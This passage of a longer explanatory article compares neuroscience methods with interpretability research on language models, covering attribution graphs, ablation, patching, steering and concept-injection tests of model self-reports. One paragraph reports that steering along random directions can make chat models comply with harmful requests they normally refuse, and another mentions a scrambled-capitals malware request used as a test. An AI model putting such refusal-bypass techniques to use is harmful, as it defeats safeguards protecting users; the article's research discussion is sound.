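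This is partly because neurons also communicate by releasing molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and can reach cells they aren't connected to. A neuron called RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced clear responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The same comparison found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

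The diagram also leaves the effect of many connections unclear, because one neuron can send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner. Builders of simulated worms therefore need the measured responses too. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, stimulates simulated neurons one at a time and compares the results with the atlas.

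Randi and colleagues also found that their measurements predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. The worms were immobilised and came from an engineered strain that moves less than normal, so some of the numbers may differ in healthy animals. But the wiring diagram would still omit chemical signals and leave the signs of some connections ambiguous.

### Large weights that carry nothing

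A trained network has neither of these problems, because its weights give the sign and strength of every connection and its units affect each other only through the architecture. If the worm's wiring diagram failed to explain its behavior only because the diagram was incomplete, a network's weights should be enough to explain what the network does.

Weights alone can still mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose an input x can affect an output through two middle units, A and B, which replace negative values with zero:

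A = f(10x − 5), B = f(0.5x), output = 8A + 0.4B.

Multiplying the weights along each path gives 10 × 8 = 80 through A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through B, so a map of the weights would make the path through A look 400 times as important. That is roughly right when x is 1, since A contributes 40 and B contributes 0.2. But when x is 0.3, A receives 3 − 5 = −2 and outputs 0, so the whole output of 0.06 comes through B.

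Transformers add a further difficulty. Faskowitz and colleagues describe the brain's physical connections as sparse, with few links out of all the possible ones, perhaps because long axons are costly. In a transformer, almost everything connects to everything later on, because all the layers share the residual stream. If unit j writes to the stream along direction uⱼ and a later unit i reads from it along direction vᵢ, the strength of the link between them is

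Vᵢⱼ = vᵢ · uⱼ.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls such products virtual weights. The network doesn't store them, but they can be computed from its trained weights. The virtual weights between two layers are the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. If the connection also passes through an attention head, that head's value and output matrices go between these two, and the result is multiplied by the attention number aₜₛ, which changes with the input.

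GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers and 3,072 MLP units per layer, so there are 66 × 3,072², or about 623 million, virtual weights between MLP units, not counting attention heads. Hardly any are exactly zero, because two random directions in the model's 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036, which gives even unrelated units a weak link. Researchers tracing a network therefore have to find out which connections matter, rather than which ones exist, as they would in a brain.

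### Links between features that never meet

Features are easier to interpret than units, so researchers also calculate virtual weights between features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for an 18-layer language model at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. They examined the strongest links of a feature that makes the model say the name of a game. Some made sense, such as a link with a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many were with features that had no clear connection to games.

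Two features can have a large virtual weight between them but never be active on the same text, so the connection has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. It arises because millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. In a check of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found that even among positive virtual weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

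One remedy is to adjust each virtual weight by how the two features behave on real text. If aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, the adjusted link is

Vₜₛ × mean(aₛaₜ) / mean(aₜ).

The fraction is the source's average activation, giving more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. If two features have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together, the adjusted link is zero. If the virtual weight is 0.01 but the source averages 40 when the target is active, the adjusted link is 0.4.

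With this adjustment, far more of the game feature's links made sense. But the second example shows that it can also let correlation raise a negligible connection to the top of the list. The adjustment also hides inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together, so an important link gets a value of zero. NeuroCogMap also computes the links between its parcels by comparing directions, so interference can affect them.

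### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by tracing one prompt at a time. They produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on the prompt and their effects on each other and on the next token.

They start by training a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers can then trace connections between features without passing through the MLP's own units. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

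aₗ = J(Eₗxₗ), and ŷₗ = the sum of Dₖₗaₖ over all layers k up to l.

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists the feature activations, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. Training determines the matrices E and D. The function J sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate predictions that use few features.

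Ameisen and colleagues replace the real MLP outputs with the predictions and call the result a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. The tests left out easy tokens, which the original predicted correctly with more than 80% confidence, but the features alone still often fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

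For a given prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction, as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then exactly matches the original's output on that prompt. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

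With those values fixed, the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is simply

effect = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The effects on a target add up to its value before the threshold. For example, a source with an activation of 3 and a link of 0.5 contributes 1.5, another with an activation of 2 and a link of −0.25 contributes −0.5, and together they give the target a value of 1. Multiplying by the activation also deals with silent paths.

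Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of each effect and divides by the total for each target, so that the inputs to every target add up to one. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

If half of the input to the final token comes from feature P, and 80% of P's input comes from feature Q, then Q has an influence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 through P, plus any influence along other routes. By default, the program keeps the features that account for about 80% of the total influence. This usually leaves about 10% of the features and 0.2% of the links.

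Because the program takes absolute values, it gives high scores to two inputs of +5 and −5, although they cancel completely. A feature can therefore survive pruning even when another input cancels its effect on the target.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group related features by hand. For example, they merge three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts into one box when it matters only that the word starts with D. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tested could make all the groups they needed. The final diagram, which is what most readers see, therefore depends on human judgement as well as calculation.

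### Tracing an addition

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found that the model neither carries the one nor simply recalls the sum.

The model splits the problem into parallel routes. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination of last digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other routes use approximate sizes to narrow the answer to around 92. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

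The features for particular combinations of digits, such as 6 and 9, have a mathematical explanation. Before the threshold, a feature that reads two numbers x and y directly has the value

p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c,

where u and v are the contributions of the two numbers and c is a constant. It follows that p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4), because both sides contain the same terms. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both values on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. A feature that tried to detect "the sum is 5" in one step would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. The model needs a step in between, and the features for digit combinations provide it.

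To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model then confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if a separate route handles size, and the last digit became what 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for 9 didn't fit this pattern, because the model answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give an answer ending in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

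Ameisen and colleagues also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and calculated virtual weights only between features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the links now made sense, and the same general structure appeared without reference to any one prompt. This gives some support to Olah's view that weights reveal function. As with the stereo vision network, which also had one narrow task, the wiring became readable only over a small range of inputs. For most other topics, the researchers found the links between features hard to understand unless they tied them to a prompt.

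### Checking the paths

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may not work like the original. The researchers therefore change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Some of these checks provide stronger evidence than others. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a certain word more likely. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the graph's link from A to B is calculated from the same weights that carry the intervention's effect. Checking whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely is a better test of the graph.

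Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later features. The ranking of these effects correlated at 0.72 with the ranking the graph predicted, which is good evidence that the graphs capture much of what matters. They also applied the same disturbance to the corrected replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged over the following layers. As with Renauld's tracing networks, small errors build up along a path, so a long chain of features is less reliable than a short one.

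Some of the tests were also set up in ways that made an effect easier to find. The researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its value, because setting it to zero changed too little. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A prediction confirmed under these conditions shows that the features can influence the answer in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence of how much they normally influence it.

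Cross-layer features can also create a shortcut that the original model doesn't take. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, after which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features into the first layer, which shortened the graph and hid this interaction. If the original model works like the per-layer version, the shorter graph has the right start and end but the wrong route, much like a false bundle in tractography.

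Other failures leave gaps in the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a malware request written in scrambled capitals, the graph contained almost nothing but error terms at the scrambled words. It showed active refusal features, but the researchers could not trace them back to the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained too little text of that kind.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. The researchers found that features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents facts about someone, the main reason may be that the "can't answer" features failed to activate, which a graph of active features doesn't show. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, so they had to suspect beforehand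 that familiarity mattered.

A companion study used the method on nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore selected successes and don't show how well the method would work on a prompt chosen at random.

The method has spread beyond its inventors. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for studying networks, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. The computing time isn't prohibitive for smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the smallest Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight version takes about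 3,800 hours.

### Why the model looked there

Holding the attention numbers fixed simplifies the calculation but leaves out part of the explanation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the attention heads copied from that word instead of another. On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

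Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. An attention head's queries and keys both come from the residual stream. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the head's score for a pair of positions splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢ · Mgⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

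The features fᵢ have activations aᵢ at the query position, the features gⱼ have activations bⱼ at the key position, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. Researchers can list the largest terms to see which pairs of features raised the attention score most.

In the Aunt Sally example, important terms paired features at the second "Aunt" with a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. An earlier set of heads had moved that information to "Sally" by attending to the title before it. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced typical aunt names instead.

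They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a word, later heads make up for it. Consistent with this, when they prevented the other heads from changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Such redundancy could easily hide a head's effect when heads are tested one at a time.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads were responding to features that mark a correct answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features on option B and added them to the wrong options, and they report that the results confirmed this explanation. They also used the method to explain how the model finds opposites. The model normally answers "grand" (large) when a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing the "opposite" features that guide certain heads made it answer with French words for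 "small" instead.

A score still doesn't fully determine how much a head attends to a word, because that also depends on the other words' scores. If one word scores 5 and the only other word scores 1, the first gets 98% of the attention. If the other word scores 6, the first gets 27%. To explain the attention a word receives, a researcher has to examine the other words' scores too, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding the ones that matter.

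Building the graph also involves a trade-off. Finding out which heads carried a signal requires avoiding long chains of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of 12 heads at each layer, which gives 13⁵, or 371,293, possible sequences. The graph therefore uses features at every layer, from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that each link passes through at most one layer of heads. But the links then include the nonlinear MLPs that transcoders had bridged, so a link measured on one prompt may not hold when the activations change.

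### Training a network with fewer connections

All these methods look for a few important connections among an enormous number. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models in which most of the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a typical unit has only a few connections to explain.

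They then gave the models simple tasks with Python code and removed every part that a task didn't need. At similar accuracy in predicting text, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for it has two MLP units near the start of the model, one that detects any quotation mark and one that distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The researchers could read these steps almost directly from the wiring. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and removing its few connections makes the model fail at the task.

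A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model that performs equally well. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between performance and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a commercial model has.

A readable circuit in a sparse model also doesn't explain how an ordinary model does the same task, since the two may use different methods. To address this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with added layers that translate activations between them. In early tests, changing an interpretable part of the sparse model and translating the result produced a matching change in the ordinary model's behaviour.

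## Optogenetics-like control of chosen units and directions

Researchers who trace a path through a network usually confirm it by changing a feature along the path and checking the output. Neuroscientists run the same kind of test on brains, using light to switch chosen cells on or off. They have found that silencing a group of cells can alter behaviour for reasons that have little to do with what those cells normally do. Full access to a network removes most of the practical difficulty, but researchers still have to work out what they can conclude from a change in behaviour, or from no change.

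### Necessity and sufficiency

Silencing cells tests whether a behaviour needs them, and activating them tests whether they are enough to produce it. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, describe an experiment in which rats had to tell sounds apart. Broadly disturbing the auditory cortex made the rats worse at the task. Stimulating only the neurons that project from there to the striatum, a deeper region, pushed the rats' choices in the direction predicted by the neurons' preferred frequencies. The second result is much stronger evidence, because almost any damage can make an animal worse at a task, but few disturbances would bias its choices in a predicted direction.

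A part can be sufficient without being necessary. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, in the hippocampus. Researchers had argued in several studies that animals don't need it to retrieve a memory, yet activating it can be enough to trigger retrieval. A failed necessity test therefore shows only that the animal could do without the region under the conditions of that experiment.

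Optogenetics also has side effects. Allen, Singer and Boyden (2015), in *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments*, note that the light can warm the tissue, which makes some neurons more active, and that silenced neurons sometimes fire in rebound. They recommend shining the same light on animals whose neurons carry a harmless fluorescent protein instead of the light-driven one. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that light meant to silence a region may only reduce its activity.

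None of this applies to a unit that a program sets to zero. But Allen and colleagues also describe side effects that arise simply because neurons are connected, as units in an artificial network are. Exciting some neurons can recruit inhibitory ones, which may then silence the cells the experimenter was trying to excite.

### Disturbances downstream

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after permanently losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers used a drug to temporarily silence a much smaller part of the motor cortex, all five rats tested did far worse. They later removed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it performed as well as before. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted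 the skill.

Experiments in zebra finches showed the reason. The brain area Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which generates the timing of the song. Birds sang normally two days after permanently losing Nif, but temporarily silencing it reduced their song to something like a young bird's babbling, much like the song of birds without HVC. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side, HVC's activity collapsed and then recovered, and the song was reliably back by the second day. HVC had depended on steady input from Nif to stay active. A researcher who had only silenced Nif would probably have concluded that it stored part of the song.

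A trained network's weights are fixed, so a model with a part removed does not recover and stays in a state like the rat's just after the injection. Suppose a later unit computes f(a + b − 5), where f replaces negative values with zero, a is always 5, and b is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. The unit's output equals b. If a researcher sets a to zero, the unit outputs zero for every sentence and the model loses the information about grammatical number, even though a carried none of it, being the same for every sentence.

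### Activity that never occurs naturally

Jazayeri and Afraz compare the problem to a Martian studying a clock with a tool that can move every atom separately. The Martian would learn little about how the clock works by moving atoms at random. It would learn much more by turning a whole cogwheel, because that keeps the atoms in their usual positions relative to each other.

Each pattern of neural activity can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The patterns that occur naturally during a task fill only a small part of this space, called the intrinsic manifold. For example, if two units always have the same value, their manifold is the line a₁ = a₂. Starting from (1, 1), raising both units to 2 stays on the line, but setting only the first to 0 gives (0, 1), a combination the rest of the system has never received.

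If a network's natural activity lies on a manifold with few dimensions, a random perturbation will nearly always move the activity off it. When natural activity varies in k of N dimensions, typically only √(k/N) of the perturbation's length lies within those k dimensions. With k = 10 and N = 4,096, that is about 5%.

Such disturbances can have strange effects. Jazayeri and Afraz cite an experiment that used spots of light smaller than any the eye receives naturally to stimulate single cone cells in people's retinas. People saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. These results are useful to researchers who already know that colour vision depends on three types of cone, but someone who started from the results might never have discovered the three types.

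A lack of effect is even harder to interpret. If an unnatural disturbance leaves behaviour unchanged, the region may be irrelevant, the disturbance may have involved too few neurons, or it may have changed the relevant neurons' activity in the wrong way. In mice, silencing the premotor cortex in one hemisphere did not affect the signals that prepare a movement, because the other hemisphere compensated. Silencing it in both hemispheres badly disrupted those signals, even when the total volume silenced was the same.

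### Ablation and activation patching

Network researchers have several ways to remove a part's contribution, and these differ in how unnatural the result is. Let a(x) be the part's activation on input x, and let m(x) be some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Holding the activation at a fixed value c gives the effect

Δ = m(x) − m(x, with a set to c).

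Zero ablation replaces the chosen activation with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input and averages the effect over several such inputs.

Mean ablation fixes the problem in the example above, because replacing a with its average of 5 changes nothing. It preserves the kind of steady input that HVC lost. But a unit may never take its average value. For example, a unit that is at 10 on 5% of inputs and at 0 on the rest averages 0.5. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units in image classifiers to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero.

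Resample ablation always uses a value that the part actually takes, though it can still produce an unnatural combination with the other activations. It is also noisy. If half of the alternative sentences also have plural subjects, half of the replacements leave the number signal unchanged, so the average effect is half that of always switching to singular.

Activation patching chooses x′ deliberately, so that the two inputs differ in one respect. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of Ireland is" and "The capital of France is", then copy one activation from the first run into the second. The usual score is the share of the difference that the copy restores:

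R = (m_patched − m_France) / (m_Ireland − m_France).

If m is the preference for "Dublin" over "Paris", and it is 6 on the Irish prompt, −2 on the French one and 4 after patching, then R = 6/8, or 75%. Copying the activation from the Irish run into the French one tests whether it is enough to restore "Dublin", while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation is necessary for the model to output "Dublin".

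Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews several cases in which researchers controlled a network by changing its activations. In one, altering as few as four units changed whether a language model expressed a particular fact. In another, a model trained on lists of moves from Othello games had learned a representation of the board. When researchers edited its activations so that a probe read a different board position, the moves it suggested also changed. The Othello result is more persuasive because the researchers predicted a specific new behaviour rather than only disrupting an existing one.

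### Redundant units

Removing one part at a time fails when another part can do the same job. Suppose units A and B both have the value 1 when a sentence's subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, and the next layer takes the larger of the two. The model writes "are" if the result is above ½ and "is" otherwise. For a plural subject:

| Ablation | A | B | Larger value | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
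| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | are |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | is |

Patching gives a different answer from ablating one unit at a time. If a researcher sets A to 1 in a sentence with a singular subject, the model writes "are", so A is sufficient but not necessary. If the next layer took the smaller value instead, each unit would be necessary but not sufficient. A researcher needs both tests to distinguish these arrangements.

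Testing combinations of units quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP units form about 679 million pairs and over 8 trillion groups of three. Morcos and colleagues therefore removed more and more units in random order and plotted how fast accuracy fell. Accuracy fell sooner in networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels than in networks trained on the true ones. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images also kept their accuracy better under ablation than the five that did worst. Removing single units may therefore reveal least in the networks that generalise best.

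### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues also tested the old assumption that a unit which responds strongly to one kind of thing must matter for recognising it. They borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class of image that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

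They then ablated units one by one and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity score. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a larger one trained on ten kinds of object, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, but the results were similar with a measure that counts such information.

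Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy was the wrong measure. They confirmed that removing one unit barely changes average accuracy, but found that accuracy on a few classes can fall sharply. Removing a unit that responds to beds, for example, badly damaged recognition of scenes that contain them. A selective unit may therefore matter a great deal for its own class even if removing it hardly affects the average. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points on one class lowers average accuracy by just 0.05 points.

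Ablation also can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place, because the network was trained with those units present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks from scratch with a loss term that penalised selectivity. One image classifier became 2.5 times less selective without losing any accuracy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that less selective networks were also more robust to natural kinds of image corruption. The localizer results fit this pattern, in that a unit's response to a contrast was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that unit.

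### Later layers that compensate

Units A and B in the example are both active all the time. Language models also contain parts that contribute more when another part is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind, using prompts such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball).

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's score:

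dₗ = (w · aₗ) / σ.

Here aₗ is the layer's output, w is the direction that raises the answer's score above that of the average token, and σ is the model's final rescaling factor. To measure the total effect, the researchers replaced aₗ with the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the score. Removing a layer's output should also affect later layers that use it, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. It was smaller for most prompts and layers.

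The cause was in later layers. Ablating attention layer 18 on some prompts made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. Suppose layer 18 adds 4 to the score, layer 20 adds 1 and the MLPs subtract 2, for a total of 3. After the ablation, layer 18 adds nothing, layer 20 adds 3 and the MLPs subtract 1, for a total of 2. Layer 18's direct effect is 4, but the total effect of ablating it is only 1, so ablation alone would make it look a quarter as important as it is.

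This model trained without dropout, which switches off random units and so encourages redundancy, so the effect can't be a response to parts going missing in training. It also differs from compensation in an animal. Allen and colleagues describe mice that recruited another brain region to recall a fear when part of the hippocampus was silenced for 30 minutes, but not when it was silenced briefly. A network compensates within a single run, with no change to its weights. Layer 20 still computes the same function, which gives a larger output when the residual stream lacks what layer 18 usually adds.

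Rescaling can add to the effect. If the final stream vector has length 10 and a layer supplies a component of length 6 at right angles to the rest, removing that layer leaves a vector of length 8. The model then divides by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution grows by 25%.

Researchers can prevent later parts from compensating by holding them at their original values, as Kamath and colleagues did with attention heads. This gives a cleaner measure of what a part normally contributes, but it is a worse guide to what would happen if a developer deleted the part, which the total effect measures. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether layer 20 restores only the answer's score or also the other information that later layers would have taken from layer 18.

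### Patching through a dormant path

Many researchers patch a direction instead of a whole layer, since a feature rarely lines up with one unit. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

a_new = a + (v·a′ − v·a)v,

which gives a the same position along v as a′ and leaves everything else alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can produce a convincing but false result.

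A network might have two units, c and d, neither of which explains how it uses a feature. Unit c is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Unit d strongly affects the output, but it is 0 on every natural input. If a researcher patches the component along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the feature, (1, 0), into one without it, (0, 0), the result is (½, ½). Unit d has moved from 0 to ½, so the output changes as if v were the direction that carries the feature. In fact, v correlates with the feature because it includes c, but patching along it changes the output through d, which is inactive in normal use.

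Makelov and colleagues found such illusions in real language models as well as in the mathematical example. They ask for further evidence that a patched direction carries the feature in normal use, but they don't conclude that researchers should stop patching directions.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Neither side disputes the arithmetic, but in a real network nearly any useful direction will have some component that the next layer ignores, so finding such a component doesn't make an explanation false. A researcher can remove that component and patch again.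 In the example above, removing c leaves only d, which is 0 on both inputs, so the patch does nothing and the illusion disappears.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) assumed that the best place to change a fact is where patching shows the model holds it. Their method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right city. It then restores one original activation at a time to test which ones bring back "Seattle". Among the MLPs, the effects were strongest in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues then successfully changed facts by editing the weights of an MLP layer in that region.

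Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tried editing the same facts at other layers. Edits often worked far from where tracing had located the fact, and tracing did not help identify the best MLP layer for replacing an old fact with a new one. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one kind, the tracing results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

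Tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to recover the answer, whereas an edit only has to override that answer. An edit can do so from any layer that writes strongly enough to the residual stream, so its success is weak evidence about where the fact was. If layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 15 that adds 5 to the score for "Paris" will outweigh it, even though layer 15 had no part in recalling the fact. Makelov and colleagues connected the mismatch between tracing and editing to their own result, since some edits can work through the same kind of dormant path.

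### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

x ← x + αv.

The number α sets the strength. Common choices of v are the difference between mean activations on texts with and without some property, and the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction can make the model talk about the bridge. But the experiment is a poor guide to how much the feature influences ordinary text, because the value was far outside the natural range.

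Steering has performed poorly compared with simpler ways of controlling a model. In AxBench, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gave a zero overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89. Steering averaged about 0.24 with a difference of means, about 0.17 with sparse autoencoder features, and about 0.54 with directions learned by training on examples.

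The scoring captures a trade-off that measuring only the concept would miss. A weak push may leave the concept out of an otherwise fluent answer, while a strong push brings it in but damages the answer. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 3/(½ + ½ + 2) = 1, compared with an ordinary average of 1.5.

The effect also varies from one prompt to the next. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the same direction could work well on some inputs and push others the opposite way. Some directions also stopped working after reasonable changes to the wording of the prompt. Reporting only an average can hide opposite effects. If steering raises a score by 2 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average is still a gain of 0.8.

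Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to the chosen direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering along even random directions could make chat models comply with harmful requests they normally refuse. A researcher who steers along a "harmful" direction and gets harmful answers therefore needs to show that random directions of the same length produce fewer of them.

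How far a push leaves the natural range depends on what the researcher compares it with. Suppose the stream vector has a length of 100 and steering adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The total length rises only to about 112, but if activations along the steering direction normally have a standard deviation of 5, the push moves them ten standard deviations from their usual position. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that patching and other common methods often move activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others activate paths that are normally inactive. The size of a shift alone doesn't determine which kind it is. In the example with units c and d, a shift of just ½ in d was enough to give a misleading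 result.

### Concept injection

Researchers have also used steering to check what a model reports about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a method he calls concept injection: he added the direction for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Because experimenters know what they injected and when, they can check the model's report against a known answer, which is seldom possible for questions about a model's internal state.

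To get the direction for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations when the prompt asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for many other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

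A model pushed towards "bread" will talk about bread whether or not it detects the injection, and it could then infer the injection from its own text. To rule this out, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it had named the concept. He also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no, to check that injection did not simply make the model say yes.

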